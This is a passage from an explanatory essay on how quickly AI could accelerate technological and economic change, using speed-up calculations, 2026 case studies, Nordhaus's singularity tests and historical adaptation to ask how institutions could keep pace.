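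The formula for partial speed-ups gives a rough estimate of how much the slow steps limit the overall speed-up. Suppose a change normally takes 30 years from invention to widespread use. If AI speeds up four-fifths of that process (24 years) tenfold and leaves the other six years unchanged, the change takes 2.4 + 6 = 8.4 years, which is about 3.6 times as fast overall.

| Share of the 30 years that AI speeds up | Tenfold | Hundredfold | Thousandfold |
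|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.5 years | 15.2 years | 15.0 years |
| 80% | 8.4 years | 6.2 years | 6.0 years |
| 95% | 4.4 years | 1.8 years | 1.5 years |

In the middle row, a further hundredfold improvement in AI saves less than two and a half years, while halving the six slow years saves three.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that total progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field does not set the overall pace. Mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while drug development lagged. If half of all technology advanced 20 times as fast and the other half no faster than before, the average pace would be 10.5 times the old one, enough for a century of progress in a decade. But a product that needed equal amounts of work in both halves, one after the other, would arrive only 1.9 times as fast.

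Both calculations are correct, and much of the dispute is about which one matters. Averaging works for theorems and computer programs, which are useful on their own, but a new treatment or a new kind of house is useful only after people test, approve, manufacture and install it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also acknowledge that averaging has a problem, because a field can shrink as a share of the economy when its products become very cheap.

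### Three cases from 2026

Mathematicians had tried since 1991 to settle the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models proved it on 18 October 2026, and by the next day there was a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), so publishing the proof took longer than checking it. Mathematics has almost none of the slow steps, since a proof needs no factory or licence, but mathematicians still need time to understand the proof well enough to use its ideas elsewhere.

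AI can already speed up changes to software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and one engineer supervising Claude completed the work in 11 days. They averaged nearly 49,000 lines a day, more than anyone could write or even read carefully. The task suited AI unusually well because a computer could test whether the new program did what the old one did. Users can also get new software by downloading an update.

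In medicine, most of the time goes into testing drugs, not finding them. Insilico used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and had chosen the molecule by early 2021, after about 18 months of work. According to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026), the first patient in a Phase 3 trial received the drug on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, which means late 2029 at the earliest. On that schedule, testing will take nearly nine years, so an AI that found the drug instantly would have shortened the whole process by only about a seventh. AI could save more time by finding drugs with larger benefits, because those need smaller trials.

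### Looking for a singularity in economic data

If faster AI were transforming the economy, the change should eventually appear in economic statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2015) proposed several tests for whether growth in computing and AI was about to make economic growth accelerate sharply. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily information can replace conventional inputs such as labour. If it replaces them easily, a growing share of spending goes to computing as it gets cheaper, and the economy begins to grow as fast as computing does. If it does not, computing's share of spending shrinks and slower-growing industries limit overall growth.

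*Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises Nordhaus's six tests for whether a singularity is near. As one approaches, productivity growth should speed up, but it had been slowing. The share of income that goes to owners of capital should also approach 100 per cent, because machines would do nearly all the work. The summary's overall result is that there will be no singularity before 2100, and the published version of the paper, Nordhaus (2021), also concluded that none was near.

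Both indicators have since moved in the direction Nordhaus was looking for. American output per hour grew by a little under 3 per cent in 2024, compared with about 1.5 per cent a year between 2005 and 2019, but it had grown about as fast as in 2024 around 2000. Labour's share of income in American businesses fell from about 63 per cent in 2000 to about 54 per cent in late 2025, which leaves capital with about 46 per cent. At that rate, capital's share would reach 100 per cent in the 2170s. Much of the fall happened before language models existed, so it is not a sign of AI taking over.

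The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now tracks direct measures of AI's economic impact, because AI has advanced much faster than most people expected in 2021. These measures are good evidence of the present state of the economy but give little warning of coming change. Under the hyperbolic curve described in the first section, Nordhaus's tests would have been negative for most of the decade.

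Historical data are another reason to expect a delay. The Foundation for American Innovation cites work by the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that US productivity has grown along a nearly straight line for 130 years, with one upward bend around 1930. Philippon attributes the bend to electricity, although the first power stations had opened half a century earlier. On that model, the temporary rise in growth that the Foundation expects from AI would come as a series of S-curves, as one industry after another adopted AI.

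### Several eras in one career

To illustrate a century of change in a decade, MacAskill and Moorhouse replay the years from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. In this replay, people first fly nonstop across the Pacific in late 1925 and walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the participants had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a different and much riskier course.

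The minds in Hutter's thought experiment speed up along with everything else, but people would not. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which the century still lasts a hundred years but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Many human institutions run on fixed cycles. The table shows how much technological change would fall within one cycle, measured in years at the old pace. It assumes that a ten-year burst begins when the cycle does and that the old pace returns after the burst. The middle column uses the speed-up of 3.6 from the 30-year example.

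| Cycle | Change in a burst at 3.6 times the old pace | Change in a burst at 10 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| American presidential term (4 years) | 14 years | 40 years |
| Schooling from age 5 to 18 (13 years) | 39 years | 103 years |
| Human generation (25 years) | 51 years | 115 years |
| Working life (40 years) | 66 years | 130 years |

At the tenfold pace, one presidential term would span as much technological change as the world saw between 1985 and 2025. Voters would get two or three presidential elections during a century's worth of change, instead of 25. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that chief executives also tend to serve for years and that replacing them can take many months. Whoever holds power at the start of a burst would therefore make a large share of the decisions during it.

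In the past, economies adapted to new technology partly as new people entered the workforce. When American factories first bought electric motors, many used one large motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had driven. The big gains came later, when managers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of factories' mechanical power around 1900, and took about two more decades to reach half. Much of that time went into replacing old buildings and training engineers and managers to design new ones.

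The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found a similar pattern among American telephone operators, most of them young women, whom automatic switching replaced from the 1920s. Later groups of young women were about as likely to have jobs as earlier ones because they went into other occupations, such as secretarial work. But women who were already operators were more likely to have stopped working or to be in lower-paid jobs ten years after their city's exchange switched over. Overall, the labour market adjusted well, though largely through people who had not yet chosen an occupation.

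A ten-year burst would leave little time for this. A child who started school at the beginning would still be at school at the end, so people who were already adults would have to do nearly all the adapting. They could be retrained, whereas Sparrow's enhanced children could not have their genes upgraded, but retraining takes time. Suppose half of what a student learns for some occupation normally becomes outdated in 20 years. At ten times the pace, half would be outdated in two years, and three-quarters of what the student learned at the start of a four-year degree would be outdated by graduation. Training would have to become shorter and continue throughout working life, or people would have to leave more of the specialised work to AI.

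Even the pace in the slower column would be hard on people in mid-career. A 40-year working life would contain 66 years of change, which is more than most workers have ever had to absorb, though schools and companies might manage it with more frequent retraining.

### Whether AI could also speed up adaptation

Societies also have to adapt to new dangers, and Chan and colleagues worry most about cases in which AI speeds up a threat more than the defence against it. In computer security the two may keep pace, because software can both find and repair weaknesses. Defence is at a disadvantage in biology. AI could help design viruses and vaccines equally fast, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. A model that can help make a dangerous virus might also arrive before safeguards against misuse.

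Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish. If a government needs three years to pass a law and set up an agency while AI progresses at ten times its former pace, the agency will start work 30 years' worth of earlier progress behind the problem it was meant to solve. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments have to begin many of these preparations before they know whether an explosion will happen.

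AI could also shorten the delays. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI system helped people with opposing political views find common ground. They also mention brain-computer interfaces as a more speculative way for people to think and coordinate faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose AI tutors for politicians, systems that check claims during a debate, and AI forecasters and policy advisers.

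Governments may be slow to use this help. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best models available to the public. Leaders who choose advisers for their loyalty may also ignore good advice from an AI. A government could remove the first obstacle fairly quickly by changing its purchasing and security rules.

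How much time AI can save depends on why a step is slow. Drafting a law, comparing it with existing laws and summarising ten thousand public comments are slow because they take a lot of work, and AI can do much of that work in hours. A consultation period, a right of appeal and the interval between elections exist to give people time to object or change their minds. Officials could shorten these or hand the decisions to AI, but they would remove the protection along with the delay. Chan and colleagues warn of the same trade-off inside AI companies, where people who no longer take part in the research could lose both the chance to notice mistakes and the skill to correct them.

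An alternative is to do the slow work early. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as the point at which AI does half the labour of machine learning researchers. They also suggest speeding up algorithmic progress now, so that fewer improvements remain when the feedback loop starts and the fastest period is less extreme. That would be a gamble, because it could also start the explosion before anyone was ready. A trigger carries less risk if outsiders can measure it. A legislature could spend several years debating emergency powers and their limits, and the resulting law would take effect when AI crossed the threshold.
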